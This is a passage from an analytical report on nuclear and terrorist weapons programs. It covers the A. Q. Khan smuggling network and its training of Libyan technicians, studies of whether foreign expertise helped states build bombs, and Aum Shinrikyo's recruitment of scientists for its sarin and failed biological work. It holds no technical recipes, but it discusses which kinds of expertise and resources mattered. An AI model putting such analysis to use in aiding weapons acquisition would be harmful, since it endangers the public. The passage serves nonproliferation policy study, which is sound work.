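Khan soon quarreled with Munir Ahmad Khan (no relation), who ran Pakistan's atomic energy commission, and in July 1976 Bhutto gave him his own laboratory. The laboratory first enriched uranium in April 1978. By the mid-1980s, about a decade after Khan came home with the stolen designs, Pakistan had enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon. Munir Khan's commission developed the country's first nuclear weapons, although many people call A. Q. Khan the father of the Pakistani bomb.

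### Suppliers, middlemen and workshops

Around the mid-1980s Khan reportedly began ordering twice as many parts as Pakistan needed. His laboratory was also moving to a faster centrifuge, which left him with a surplus of the older model. Western intelligence services thought he was still buying only for Pakistan. *AQ Khan Redux?* (2023), published by the British defense research institute RUSI, describes the resulting network as a hybrid in which Khan could draw on a state laboratory's technology and on the private firms that had helped to build it.

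The laboratory provided designs and used machines. Buhary Seyed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, passed orders to suppliers and ran front companies. He had first met Khan while selling air conditioners to the laboratory. The suppliers included European engineers who had known Khan for years, such as Friedrich Tinner in Switzerland, the German Gotthard Lerch and the British businessman Peter Griffin. Others worked in Turkey and South Africa. MacCalman (2016), in *A.Q. Khan Nuclear Smuggling Network*, links the network to middlemen and businesses in more than 20 countries. Albright and Rietz, in *Closing the Tinners’ Swiss Criminal Case*, count more than 50 key members.

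Many of the people who made the parts did not know what they were for. A factory in Malaysia with about 30 permanent staff made centrifuge components, and its employees believed they were working for the oil and gas industry in Dubai. Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004) reported that Tinner's son Urs, the factory's technical consultant, took back each drawing once the staff had finished the part, telling them he was protecting trade secrets. When he left in October 2003, he reportedly took his computer's hard disk and his personnel file with him.

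Tahir told the Malaysian police that this was a "loose network" with no head or deputy head. He had an obvious interest in saying so, since investigators regarded him as the deputy, but he was partly right, because the suppliers were replaceable. When Griffin proved unsuitable for the Malaysian job, Tahir gave it to Urs Tinner. Khan was much harder to replace. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), the agency's fullest history of the Libyan program, concluded that Libya's centrifuge know-how came from one source, while intermediaries arranged the manufacturing.

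The network sold designs, components, training and continuing advice, but it was much better at supplying the first two. Its advice to Libya seems to have been sporadic. Griffin reportedly drew up the layout for a Libyan workshop and twice sent seven or eight technicians to Spain to learn to operate a machine for it. Khan and Tahir met Libyan officials in Istanbul, Casablanca and Dubai, but mostly to discuss orders. The IAEA's history mentions no resident team from Khan's laboratory. Urs Tinner came closest to providing continuous technical supervision during his 18 months at the Malaysian factory, but he was helping the network's supplier.

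### What the three customers did with their purchases

In February 2004 President George W. Bush said that Khan's network had given Iran, Libya and North Korea centrifuge designs and components, and in some cases complete machines. *Pakistan Aided Iran With Centrifuge Technology* (Kerr, 2004) quotes the speech and corrects a newspaper report that Iran had received "weapons components". The CIA had meant parts for centrifuges, which make the material for a bomb but are not part of the bomb itself.

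Iran was probably the first customer. A German engineer, Heinz Mebus, allegedly took part in talks about centrifuge designs in about 1984 or 1985. Laufer dates the first components to around 1989 and reports that Iran had received more than 2,000 components and sub-assemblies by 1995. Tahir told the police that he had shipped Iran two containers of used centrifuges in 1994 or 1995. The Iranians paid about $3 million in cash, delivered in two briefcases. Iranian scientists are also suspected of having trained in Pakistan.

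By 2023 Iran had developed at least ten models of centrifuge and enriched thousands of kilograms of nuclear material, according to RUSI. It did much of this work without Khan. Carrigan describes a case in which Iran's own engineers had to work out why their centrifuges were destroying themselves. Anyone from Khan's laboratory would have been well placed to help, so Iran probably wasn't getting much continuing advice.

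North Korea seems to have received less hardware. RUSI estimates that it got around two dozen centrifuges and some measuring equipment in about 2000. Khan visited at least 13 times and may have traded the technology for help with missiles. In 2010 the North Koreans showed Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, a modern-looking plant that appeared to have about 2,000 centrifuges running.

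Libya had already employed a foreign expert, who worked with Libyan technicians on centrifuges from the early 1980s until 1992. The IAEA reports that they never produced a machine that ran. Khan made his first offer in January 1984. A senior Libyan official listened to his account of what enrichment would require and turned him down because Libya did not have the people for it. Libya later reversed that decision and spent a great deal of money on enrichment.

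The Libyans came back in 1989, and by January 1991 they had bought designs and some parts for the older centrifuge. They felt the information was not worth what they had paid. The United Nations embargo of 1992 then helped stop the project, and much of the equipment stayed in storage in Dubai. Iranian scientists told the IAEA that they had seen and received some of this equipment.

Libya tried again in 1995. Two years later it received 20 assembled centrifuges and parts for another 200, but its engineers did not successfully test one until 2000. They then started to connect machines into cascades, the linked groups that enrich uranium in stages, but had not completed a cascade by April 2002, when they moved the equipment for security reasons.

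By then Libya had ordered 10,000 of the more advanced machines, which would have needed about a million parts. Parts began arriving in large quantities in December 2002, but none of the rotating parts were among them. The network also gave Libya documents on the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons. Libya said it had done no work with them, and the IAEA found no sign that it had. In October 2003 American and Italian authorities removed five containers of centrifuge parts from the ship BBC China. Libya renounced its program that December, having enriched no uranium.

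According to the Arms Control Association's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History*, the Libyans admitted the earlier dealings with Khan only after members of the network had contradicted their story. The IAEA called several of their later statements "not inconsistent" with its findings, which in its usage means that it had no credible evidence against them but too little information to confirm them.

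### How the Tinners taught the Libyans

A Swiss prosecution provides the most detailed public account of the network's training. The defendants were Friedrich Tinner, who specialized in valves and had dealt with Khan since the 1970s, and his sons Urs and Marco. The Swiss Federal Criminal Court's judgment, *Urteil vom 25. September 2012* (2012), cites minutes of an October 1998 meeting with Khan and Tahir, which record that the Tinners would take on the training.

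The network set up a precision workshop in Dubai, where the Tinners supplied machine tools and taught technicians, starting with basic mechanical skills and moving on to electronics and small test units. They also trained people in Turkey, wrote and translated manuals, and made new technical drawings from old blueprints. Urs scanned Khan's centrifuge drawings, and Tahir said the Libyans had received a set of the digital files. Marco handled the administration.

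Urs Tinner was an odd choice to teach centrifuge assembly. He told the court that he had never had anything to do with nuclear technology before Dubai. He had told German investigators that he found out what the machine was only during the training, when Khan gave him an assembly drawing to teach from. As a defendant he had reason to say this, and the court found his statements in Switzerland very evasive. But if his account is even roughly true, the technicians were learning to assemble centrifuges from a skilled mechanic who was himself working from a drawing. He could have taught them what he knew about machine tools, but he would not have had years of experience with centrifuges to draw on.

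Secrecy also separated the teachers from the customer, and teachers who don't know where their students work can't visit them later to see what is going wrong. The Tinners had no contact with the Libyan government. Urs said he had assumed the machines were going to Pakistan, and began to suspect otherwise when an electrician in one of the courses let slip that he lived in Libya.

The court found that the Tinners had played an important part in training staff for centrifuge plants in Libya. However, Horst Pütter, a Urenco specialist who examined the evidence, thought their efforts had gone no further than small installations for testing and practice. Albright (2023), in *A Case Study of Illicit Transfer of Nuclear and Nuclear-Related Technology*, calls the family's help critical to the Libyan program and "all but invisible" to the authorities for years. It is hard to know whether the help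 was critical, since the program never worked. The claim that it was nearly invisible is easier to accept, because customs officers can find parts in a crate, but a technician flying to Dubai for a course carries nothing suspicious.

An official audit found that 22.5 million Swiss francs from Tahir's orders had reached the Tinner family's accounts between 1996 and October 2002. In June 2003 the Tinners signed a million-dollar contract with a CIA front company, and they helped the agency expose the network. The court suspected they had helped mainly for money and to avoid punishment. It sentenced Urs to 50 months in prison and Marco to 41, about as long as they had already spent in custody, and gave their father a suspended sentence of 24 months.

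This evidence calls for some caution. The judgment rests on a plea bargain, so prosecutors never had to prove their case in a full trial, and Tahir had not given his account as formal testimony. The Swiss government had also ordered the seized files destroyed, about 900,000 according to Albright and Rietz, because it considered them too dangerous to keep and the United States was pressing it to hand them over or destroy them. Copies of some documents later turned up in an archive.

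### Why Libya never had a working plant

The missing parts and the interception of the BBC China explain why Libya had no large plant at the end of 2003. Even well-trained staff cannot run a centrifuge without its rotating parts. But neither event explains why Libya made slow progress with the older model. It had 20 assembled machines in 1997 and took three years to get one through a test. That was before the shipments with the missing parts, and well before the interception.

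The seizure matters more for explaining why the program ended. Western intelligence already had sources inside the network, and the containers gave American and British negotiators evidence they could show the Libyans without exposing those sources. Without the seizure, Libya might have kept waiting for the rest of its order.

RUSI reports that some of the equipment was also of very poor quality and that Khan had to replace it. Some faults could have been deliberate, since the Tinners were working with the CIA by 2003. The Swiss court could not tell whether they had sabotaged anything, because the government had destroyed the files on their work for the Americans.

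This leaves a shortage of expertise and poor management, which are hard to separate. The political scientist Braut-Hegghammer (2016), in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, blames the weakness of the Libyan state. Qadhafi had dismantled most of its institutions in the 1970s. Scientists often did not come to work, and the regime could hardly fire them because it had so few. It hired foreigners, including Egyptians who went on strike in 1977 and apparently won better conditions. Expensive instruments broke and nobody could repair them. Staff left other equipment in its packaging because they feared the unsteady power supply would ruin it.

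The Stimson Center's *Lessons from Libya’s Nuclear Disarmament 20 Years On* also concludes that Libya's money and black-market help were not enough because of mismanagement and weak institutions. An anecdote from George Tenet, who then ran the CIA, fits this conclusion. The CIA believed that Khan had charged Libya $100 million. When the Americans mentioned that figure, the Libyans replied that they had thought the price was $200 million.

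Poor management looks like the deeper cause. The Libyan official correctly identified the shortage of trained people in 1984, and the regime then had almost twenty years to educate some. Many other states that lacked nuclear scientists sent students abroad. Libya spent its money on equipment instead, and even ten years with a resident foreign expert did not produce a working centrifuge. Libya's scientists also failed to come to work. Better instruction from Khan's engineers would not have fixed that, though it might have led to an earlier first successful test.

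Iran and North Korea strengthen this explanation, since they apparently got less from Khan than Libya ordered and achieved far more. But the comparison is not quite fair, because both countries kept working for many years after Libya stopped and did a lot of their own buying abroad. If Libya had continued until 2023, it might have had a plant too, though its record up to 2003 gives little reason to expect one.

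A program that fails to build up know-how is also easier to end. Agahi (2026) points out in *You can destroy a facility. What about knowledge?* that scientists keep their tacit knowledge when a country gives up or loses a nuclear program. Libya's scientists had little such knowledge to keep. IAEA inspectors who visited the country's universities and military institutes concluded that its capabilities were not suited to designing or making weapon components.

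### How much the Pakistani state approved

In February 2004 Khan confessed on Pakistani television and said he had initiated the transfers himself. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him, and Khan spent several years under house arrest. The government maintained that he had acted alone and without its knowledge. Khan later said he had only followed orders.

Albright and Rietz largely discount Khan's later account, which they link to his efforts to restore his reputation. They think he sold to Libya and Iran without government authority and went beyond what the government had approved for North Korea. The Wilson Center's *The Black Market in Nuclear Technology* is more critical of the government, saying it knew about his activities and "turned a blind eye" because its own weapons program needed him. The dispute continues partly because Pakistan never let American or IAEA officials question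 Khan.

The evidence of official involvement is strongest for North Korea. Military personnel from Khan's laboratory traveled there with him, and Pakistan was buying North Korean missile technology while short of foreign currency. Khan said that the army chief, General Jehangir Karamat, had known about an exchange of enrichment help for missiles, which Karamat denied. Iran's payments, by contrast, went in briefcases to an apartment Khan used in Dubai, which looks more like private business than an agreement between governments.

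The claim that Pakistan's government knew nothing about the sales is untenable. Tahir said that centrifuges and uranium gas for Libya had left Pakistan by air. Musharraf also admitted that suspicions about Khan's sales were a critical reason for removing him from the laboratory in March 2001. The government therefore had suspicions by then at the latest, yet it failed to stop the network, which went on supplying Libya for more than two years. This evidence falls well short of proving that the government ordered the sales.

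If Khan really deceived his government for fifteen years, another such network might arise in any state with a nuclear laboratory and a powerful, poorly supervised director. If he needed the tolerance of his superiors, there are fewer possible suppliers, because a government would have to accept the risk of being caught.

### Who could buy from such a network

No comparable network came to light in the two decades after the seizure of the BBC China, according to RUSI. Khan had an unusual combination of stolen designs, a state laboratory in which to make them work, thirty years of business contacts and freedom from close supervision. RUSI warns that North Korea could pose a similar threat, but expects that its leaders would have to approve any sales. Demand may also be limited, since Iran and North Korea learned to buy parts for themselves. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has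 No Clothes*, doubts that a determined state needs such a supplier.

All of Khan's confirmed customers were governments, and not every government he approached wanted to buy. An Iraqi memo that inspectors found in 1995 describes an offer in late 1990 of a bomb design and help with enrichment. Iraq apparently turned it down because it suspected a sting. Iraq had already bought centrifuge know-how from Germans, but it still could not easily tell a real offer from a trap. A terrorist group would have found that even harder because it has more reason to fear infiltration.

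There is no public evidence that the network sold to terrorists, and the Pakistani scientists who met Osama bin Laden are a separate case. Khan had commercial reasons to prefer governments, which could place orders worth tens of millions of dollars and had somewhere to put thousands of centrifuges. Still, someone in the network might have dealt with a private buyer. Some members sold to whoever paid, and Albright and Rietz report that some even supplied India, Pakistan's main rival.

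A rich terrorist group could perhaps have found the $3 million that Iran paid for two containers of used centrifuges. It would then have needed uranium, many more centrifuges, a building with reliable power, and trained staff willing to spend years in hiding. Libya had territory, oil revenue and its own government, but it could not turn similar purchases into a working enrichment plant. The training would have been more useful to a small group than the centrifuges, but the courses taught technicians to work in a plant that the group would not have had.

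The digital files were the only product an individual could have bought, stored and used in secret. The IAEA found that much of the network's sensitive information, including material on weapon design, was in electronic form. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that this potentially gave access to an unlimited number of clients, whether governments or individuals. Albright and Rietz suspected in 2012 that the Tinners still had centrifuge and weapon designs.

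A buyer of those files would have received a good deal of written knowledge for very little money, but no nuclear material and no one to explain the drawings. The lack of material would have stopped most groups. A group that had somehow stolen weapons material would have had more use for the files, and its main difficulty might then have been finding someone who could understand them.

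## Whether outside expertise decided which states built nuclear weapons

Libya bought centrifuges, designs and training but never enriched any uranium. China and Israel also had foreign help, and each had a nuclear weapon within a decade of receiving that help. Because individual cases point both ways, several scholars have compared many countries. They reach different conclusions, partly because they define help differently.

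### Government help and the odds of getting a bomb

Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, followed 156 countries year by year from 1945 to 2000 and recorded which had received "sensitive nuclear assistance" from a more advanced nuclear state. He defined this as help designing and building weapons, a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or help building plants that could produce such material. He excluded ordinary reactors, scientific exchanges and missiles, and required at least two sources for each transfer.

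By his count, nine countries acquired nuclear weapons in those years, and three of them (Israel, China and Pakistan) had received sensitive assistance. The other six acquired them without it. Of the twelve countries that received assistance, nine had no nuclear weapon by 2000, though North Korea tested one in 2006. Assistance was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient, but a quarter of the recipients had the bomb by 2000, compared with about 4 percent of the other countries.

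That comparison flatters the help, because most of the other countries never tried to build a bomb. Kroenig therefore used a hazard model, which estimates how much a factor changes a country's chance of acquiring nuclear weapons in any one year. He controlled for income, industrial capacity, long-running rivalries, alliances with nuclear powers, democracy and trade. The model gives each factor a coefficient, b, and multiplies the yearly chance by e^b, where e is about 2.718. For sensitive assistance b was 2.093:

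e^2.093 ≈ 8.1

A country that had received assistance was about eight times as likely to acquire nuclear weapons in a given year as a similar country that had not. When Kroenig looked only at the 18 countries with weapons programs, the figure fell to about 4.4 times. The lower figure is more useful here, because know-how can only help a country that is trying to build a weapon. But its standard error implies a 95 percent range from about 1.1 to 17, so the real benefit could have been slight or very large.

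Industrial capacity had a much larger estimated effect. Among the same 18 countries, those that made their own steel and could generate more than 5,000 megawatts of electricity were about 26 times as likely as the others to succeed in a given year.

The result for assistance depends on very few countries. It held when Kroenig dropped Israel, China and Pakistan from the data one at a time, but it was no longer statistically significant when he dropped any two of them. He found this unsurprising, since only one country that had succeeded with assistance then remained, but it means that the finding depends on interpreting those three histories correctly.

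In all three cases, the experts came with equipment. France built Israel a large reactor and a plant for extracting plutonium, gave it a weapon design, trained its scientists, and let Israeli observers attend French nuclear tests. The Soviet Union sent China key parts for its plants and trained Chinese technicians. China later helped Pakistan enrich uranium, and its technicians stayed until the plant was fully working. That was far more help than Khan's customers got from a course in Dubai.

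Kroenig thinks such help let recipients copy proven designs, learn from people with tacit knowledge, save money, and finish before other governments could stop them. His data cannot separate these benefits, so we cannot tell from them what the visiting experts alone contributed. Dennis doubts that China's help sped up the Pakistani bomb by much.

### Why others say nearly every nuclear state had help

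According to the publisher's description of Kroenig's later book, *Exporting the Bomb* (2011), nearly every country with a nuclear arsenal received substantial help at some point. Albright, Stricker and Wood (2013) similarly write in *Future World of Illicit Nuclear Trade* that almost all of the roughly two dozen countries that had pursued or obtained nuclear weapons over the previous fifty years "depended importantly on foreign supplies", and that almost all benefited from another country's classified information.

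These statements are compatible with Kroenig's three out of nine because they use a much wider definition of help. Albright and his coauthors include goods a program bought from companies and secrets its spies stole. By that standard, the Soviet Union and South Africa both had help, and so did Britain and the United States, which worked together on the Manhattan Project. None of this meets Kroenig's definition of sensitive assistance.

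Almost every country that tried to build nuclear weapons had foreign help, including countries that failed, so foreign help explains little about which ones succeeded.

Scholars also disagree about the effect of civilian nuclear aid. According to the Rising Powers Initiative, Matthew Fuhrmann argues in a book that countries giving peaceful nuclear assistance inadvertently help spread weapons. Kroenig found that countries that received help building a reactor were, if anything, less likely to acquire nuclear weapons. He suggested that some had accepted reactors in exchange for giving up the option of a bomb. *Supply to Deny*, an article in the *Journal of Global Security Studies*, also argues that nuclear supply has strengthened efforts against proliferation.

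Yugoslavia shows how training can fail to produce a weapon. From the early 1950s its young scientists and engineers studied in leading Western laboratories, and President Josip Broz Tito later ordered a bomb. By then, many of them had learned that they could have better careers abroad. Hymans (2013) reports in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* that thousands of scientists, engineers and other specialists left. The physicist Ivan Supek became a prominent campaigner against nuclear weapons, and two of the engineers went on to run the IAEA's safeguards department. A government that sends its people abroad to train cannot be sure that they will come home, or that they will want to build a bomb if they do.

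### Countries that built centrifuges on their own

Kemp studied the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries, along with formerly secret American and British government studies, and concluded that nearly any state could build a basic centrifuge without foreign help. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that he had interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, and that the technological barrier had slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s.

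Other accounts of the work give slightly different numbers. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges "using only a minimum of technical and human resources", while Jenkins, writing on the website LobeLog, says that 13 of 20 built enrichment plants without outside help. The numbers may differ because a country can need few resources and still have some help. By either count, about two thirds of the countries needed few resources or no outside help.

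Several of these countries, including Italy and Sweden, never built a bomb. They were also hardly typical. A government with good engineers can choose to work alone, while one without them is more likely to try to buy what it needs. Italy's success is therefore poor evidence of what Libya could have done unaided. Kemp's best answer is that the task has become easy enough for many or most developing countries. He makes an exception for states that don't know how to run a research program, which in his view included Libya and possibly Iraq.

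Kemp and Kroenig may both be right about different periods. Two of the three countries that Kroenig counts as having built weapons with outside help began receiving it in 1958 and 1959, well before Kemp thinks the barrier fell. Kaplow, a political scientist, complained in 2024 that most research treats the causes of proliferation as constant throughout the nuclear age. Expert help could have mattered a great deal to China in 1958 and much less to a country starting a weapons program in 1985.

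But if the technology was getting easier, later programs should have been quicker, and they were slower.

### Management

Hymans counted 17 projects in which political leaders had clearly committed to building a bomb. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, taking about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three had succeeded by 2013, taking about 17 years on average. Chance alone would produce a split this lopsided less than 1% of the time.

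Lack of money doesn't seem to explain the failures. Average income per person at the start of a project was higher in the countries that failed ($5,520) than in those that succeeded ($3,773), in constant 1990 dollars. Hymans blames management. He argues that the early nuclear powers, even Stalin's Soviet Union, let their scientists control much of their own work, while most later programs were in countries where a powerful ruler could easily overrule the technical staff or promote flatterers over competent people.

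China is less of an exception than it looks. Mao Zedong's government interfered in almost everything, but the head of its bomb project, General Nie Rongzhen, valued expertise above political reliability and saw himself as a servant of the experts. China tested a bomb in 1964, three years ahead of schedule. Two years later Mao began the Cultural Revolution, during which the authorities sent top nuclear scientists to work on pig farms. A merely competent manager might not have finished before then.

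China is also one of the three states that Kroenig counts as having succeeded with foreign help. The two explanations are fairly compatible, since Soviet training and equipment went to a project whose manager knew how to use them. Hymans thinks foreign help can greatly speed up a well-run project, but a badly run one benefits less and can even be set back by depending on it, as he believes Iraq's was.

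Hymans's argument has two weaknesses. Historians judge management after they know the result, so they tend to rate managers more highly when their programs succeeded. Good management is also hard to separate from general scientific and industrial strength, which most of the early nuclear powers had. China and India succeeded despite being poor, which supports his argument, but North Korea also succeeded, and few people would call its system respectful of scientists. Hymans allows for this by claiming only that such states usually take longer and fail more often. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test on 17 cases.

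### Help that slows a program down

Montgomery (2025), in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, argues that foreign help can itself delay a nuclear program, whereas most accounts treat poor management as a limit on how much a program gains from that help. A country may obtain a technology that its own industry cannot make or repair, then spend years trying to fit it into a program designed around something else, while foreign governments notice the purchases and respond.

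Montgomery tests this on the Khan network, a case where one would expect outside help to have worked. The plans Khan stole were incomplete and inaccurate, and they did not explain the engineers' design choices. Urenco had already abandoned the design. Pakistan gave up work on a simpler centrifuge to use these plans. Montgomery cites Kemp's estimate that the resulting machine took six years to complete, while countries that developed simpler centrifuges on their own took two years on average.

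Iran inherited the same difficulties. It recognized that the design was poor but could not test a machine based on a new design until 2009. Because Khan's customers used the same parts, Western intelligence agencies knew what to look for, and knowledge of the shared design later helped saboteurs attack Iran's uranium production. North Korea did better, but its first nuclear test used plutonium, so Khan's centrifuges did not make that test happen sooner. Montgomery concludes that the spread of this technology slowed the recipients down and was, on balance, a success for nonproliferation.

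The evidence that Khan's sales exposed his customers is strong. The comparison of six years with two is weaker, because the two-year average comes from countries that chose to work alone, and many of them probably had better industry than Pakistan. Pakistan might have taken four or five years on the simpler machine. No one knows how Iran would have done without Khan. It might have developed a better centrifuge sooner or given up.

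Montgomery expects AI to make little net difference to nuclear proliferation. He writes that it could help a program make prototypes faster but could also help other governments find centrifuge plants. The AI research he cites dates from 2021 or earlier, and he does not discuss models that can answer an engineer's questions as a hired adviser would. His argument about what a recipient can absorb would apply to those models too, since someone in the program still has to understand the answer and act on it.

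### Who gets help in the first place

All these comparisons have a selection problem. Countries that receive help differ from those that do not, and those differences may themselves affect whether a country builds a bomb.

Some of the differences between states that received help and states that did not make help look more effective than it is. Kroenig found in a separate article, also called *Exporting the Bomb*, that the supplier's strategic position mattered most in determining who got help, and that states tend to help countries that share an enemy with them. A country with a dangerous enemy would probably have tried hard to build a bomb anyway. Suppliers may also learn how capable a recipient is by working with it, as *Scientific intelligence, nuclear assistance, and bargaining* points out. A supplier that wants its ally to succeed has reason to keep helping a capable team and to stop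 helping a weak one.

Other differences make help look less effective than it is. Montgomery observes that the countries that seek help are often the least able to use it. If mainly states with weak programs seek help, it will be associated with failure even where it did some good, just as hospital patients are sicker than other people even when treatment helps them.

Kroenig tried to correct for this selection problem by matching. He paired observations of countries that had received assistance with observations of countries that had not but were similar on the factors he had controlled for earlier. The estimated effect grew to about 13 times the yearly chance, so he thought selection had hidden part of the benefit. But matching can account only for factors that someone has measured. The data don't include how determined Israel's leaders were in 1958 or how good its physicists were, and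 those differences may have mattered most.

The histories of individual countries are therefore more informative than the exact multiplier. Israel is the best evidence for a large effect. In 1958 its program consisted of an atomic energy commission and a small research reactor, and by 1967, after years of French help, it could assemble a weapon. China is the best evidence that recipients needed abilities of their own, because the Chinese finished the work themselves after Soviet help ended in 1960.

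Outside experts seem to have helped most in states that had competent scientists, a strong motive and a functioning organization, but lacked experience with some of the necessary steps. Countries with more industry and expertise could usually have managed alone, though perhaps more slowly. Those with much less, such as Libya, could not turn what they received into a working program. This conclusion rests on about a dozen countries, and the experts so often arrived with a plant or a supply of parts that how much of the benefit came from them is a matter of judgment.

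### Small groups and other weapons

None of the numbers apply to a terrorist group. Kroenig's recipients were governments with territory, budgets and years to spend, and their suppliers were governments too. Kemp's conclusion that nearly any state could build a centrifuge is also little evidence of what a group hiding in a rented building could do. Hymans calls the idea that terrorists could build a nuclear weapon entirely by themselves "a fantasy". He treats stolen or purchased material as a separate danger. The evidence from state programs is less useful for judging that danger, because producing the material was most of those programs' work.

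If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right that knowledge is the main barrier to biological weapons, an expert could make more difference to a biological program than to a nuclear one. The finding about absorption probably applies to biological programs too, since it concerns whether people can use advice. A small group needs less management than a bomb project with thousands of staff, but it has fewer people who could notice an adviser's mistake or fill in what the adviser left out. Two or three members with some laboratory training could put a group closer to China's position in 1958 than to Libya's in 1997.

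## Terrorist groups that recruited scientists

Aum Shinrikyo, al-Qaeda and the Islamic State all recruited people with scientific training to work on chemical or biological weapons. Aum, a Japanese cult, had the most money and the most graduates, and its nerve gas killed about twenty people. Al-Qaeda found several specialists but had no usable weapon when the United States invaded Afghanistan in 2001. The Islamic State made a chemical weapon and fired it in battle, but it did little harm. These groups had more money, members or territory than most terrorist groups ever will, so a smaller group could expect at least as much trouble finding experts and getting results from them.

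### How Aum Shinrikyo got its scientists

Shoko Asahara, a partly blind acupuncturist, opened a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s and turned it into a religion, Aum Shinrikyo. He first taught that his followers could prevent the end of the world, later that only they would survive it, and finally that they should bring it about. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* reports that the group grew from about 4,000 members in 1989 to about 10,000 in Japan by 1995, with perhaps tens of thousands more in Russia. A US Senate subcommittee put the group's resources at more than $1 billion, though other estimates go as low as $300 million. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Aum Shinrikyo*, the group ran restaurants and electronics businesses and required members to sign over their estates.

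Many of Aum's recruits were bright students and recent graduates, often from elite families, who wanted a more meaningful life. Some young scientists were also unhappy that few jobs awaited them, and Aum offered company, privileges and well-funded laboratories. One engineer left Japan's space program to join. Few could have expected to make weapons, because Asahara apparently turned to mass murder only after 1990, when the cult spent millions of dollars on a parliamentary election and won almost no votes. He then had to choose his weapons makers from existing members, who included many engineers but few biologists. Most were young and had little practical experience.

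Aum found it much harder to hire experienced specialists. It had influential friends in Moscow, and one of its leaders made eight trips to Russia in 1994 with a budget of $15 million to look for a nuclear bomb. The cult also tried to recruit staff from the Kurchatov Institute, a leading Russian nuclear research center. That fall, after an accident shut its sarin plant, it approached Russian chemical weapons engineers but failed to recruit any. Russian scientists' pay had collapsed by then, and Aum could offer more money than almost any other violent group. Its failure is good evidence that money alone does not get terrorists experienced weapons specialists.

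About a dozen members of Asahara's inner circle carried out the attacks themselves, while ordinary members staffed the production buildings, often without knowing what they were making. The inner circle had already committed serious crimes together. In 1988 its members secretly burned the body of a follower who had drowned during a ritual, and they later killed the man's best friend, who wanted to leave. They also murdered a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and one-year-old son. Bleek argues that each crime made the next one easier and made it harder for anyone to leave, because everyone in the circle was guilty of something. A specialist hired from outside would not have been tied to the group in this way.

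### Why the sarin killed people and the biological agents did not

In June 1994, members of the Aum Shinrikyo cult released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto, near the homes of three judges hearing a lawsuit against the cult. In March 1995, they released it on the Tokyo subway. The Public Security Intelligence Agency's *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks* gives the official toll as 8 dead and 140 injured in Matsumoto, and 13 dead and more than 5,800 injured in Tokyo. A more recent article, *Why Couldn't the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?*, puts the Tokyo deaths at 14.

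The biological program ran over roughly the same years, produced material by the ton and apparently hurt nobody. Members who accidentally inhaled it stayed well, and one who fell into a vat nearly drowned but showed no sign of illness.

Most of what outsiders know about this program comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), which draws on interviews with former members, some of them on death row. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that research, says the Japanese authorities had concentrated on the chemical weapons because those had caused casualties. Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological work, refused to talk to the researchers, so the account of his failure relies heavily on what his colleagues said.

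Endo had studied veterinary medicine and then virology, but he lacked practice with bacteria, on which the program depended. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led the study, said the work required "a hands-on feel for growing bacteria". He said in Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) that a properly trained chemist, by contrast, could follow a recipe for familiar agents.

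Leitenberg (2018) reports in *A Review of the Question of Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Terrorism* that Endo told two colleagues he had mastered a difficult laboratory procedure in two weeks. A postdoctoral researcher in a Japanese laboratory that specialized in such work had failed at the same procedure for six months and had to go abroad for training. Endo's two colleagues, a metallurgist and a physician, had no responsibility for the biological program, and Leitenberg doubts that they could have helped if they had.

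To an outsider, a virologist may look like the right person to grow bacteria. Asahara was an outsider who could not test Endo's claims, just as Perón could not test Richter's. Danzig found that Asahara's senior followers also exaggerated the progress of their own projects to win his favor.

Fear of discovery also set back the cult's weapons programs. The cult would not order dangerous material from the usual scientific suppliers, in case investigators traced the purchase, and it ended up with a harmless vaccine strain of anthrax. When police arrested three leaders for land fraud in the fall of 1990, the others assumed a raid was coming and dismantled the weapons facilities. Police action made the cult shelve its programs several times, although Danzig thought the police's pursuit of it "remarkably lax". Officers took samples after neighbors complained of a foul smell from one of the cult's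 buildings, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. Leitenberg's account differs in saying that Endo ordered some of his material directly from a research institute abroad, which a man terrified of exposure would have been unlikely to do.

Aum's sarin program succeeded and had two advantages over its biological program. Its staff were working closer to what they knew, and they could buy their equipment openly. Fear of the police cannot account for the difference, because Aum also dismantled its chemical facilities in 1990 and still went on to make sarin. Asahara's whims largely fail to explain it too, since he led both programs. He revived the biological program in 1992 for no obvious external reason, but he was no steadier about anything else. His followers searched Nikola Tesla's archive for an earthquake machine and bought land in Australia in the hope of mining uranium.

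Haste made Endo's inexperience a bigger problem. The cult began mass production without good evidence that its material could make anyone ill, and tests on mice gave it little reason to think so. A more patient group might have stopped then to find out what was wrong.

The wrong specialism therefore looks like the most important of these causes, though an experienced bacteriologist might not have been enough. Bleek thinks solving one of the program's problems would only have exposed the next. *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (Rosenau, 2001) treats the failure of such a rich and dedicated group as a sign of how much mass-casualty bioterrorism requires. Bleek agrees that it is harder than people often suppose, but he blames Aum's bungling about as much as the difficulty of the task and warns that a later group might be less inept. One case isn't enough to tell how much of the failure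 was Aum's own fault.

Haste probably also reduced the number of deaths on the subway. Asahara learned on March 18, 1995, that a police raid was likely and ordered sarin for an attack that took place two days later, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*. Police raided the cult's buildings on March 22 and arrested him in May. Japan executed him and 12 of his disciples in 2018, according to ABC News' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing*.

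### Al-Qaeda's search for a specialist

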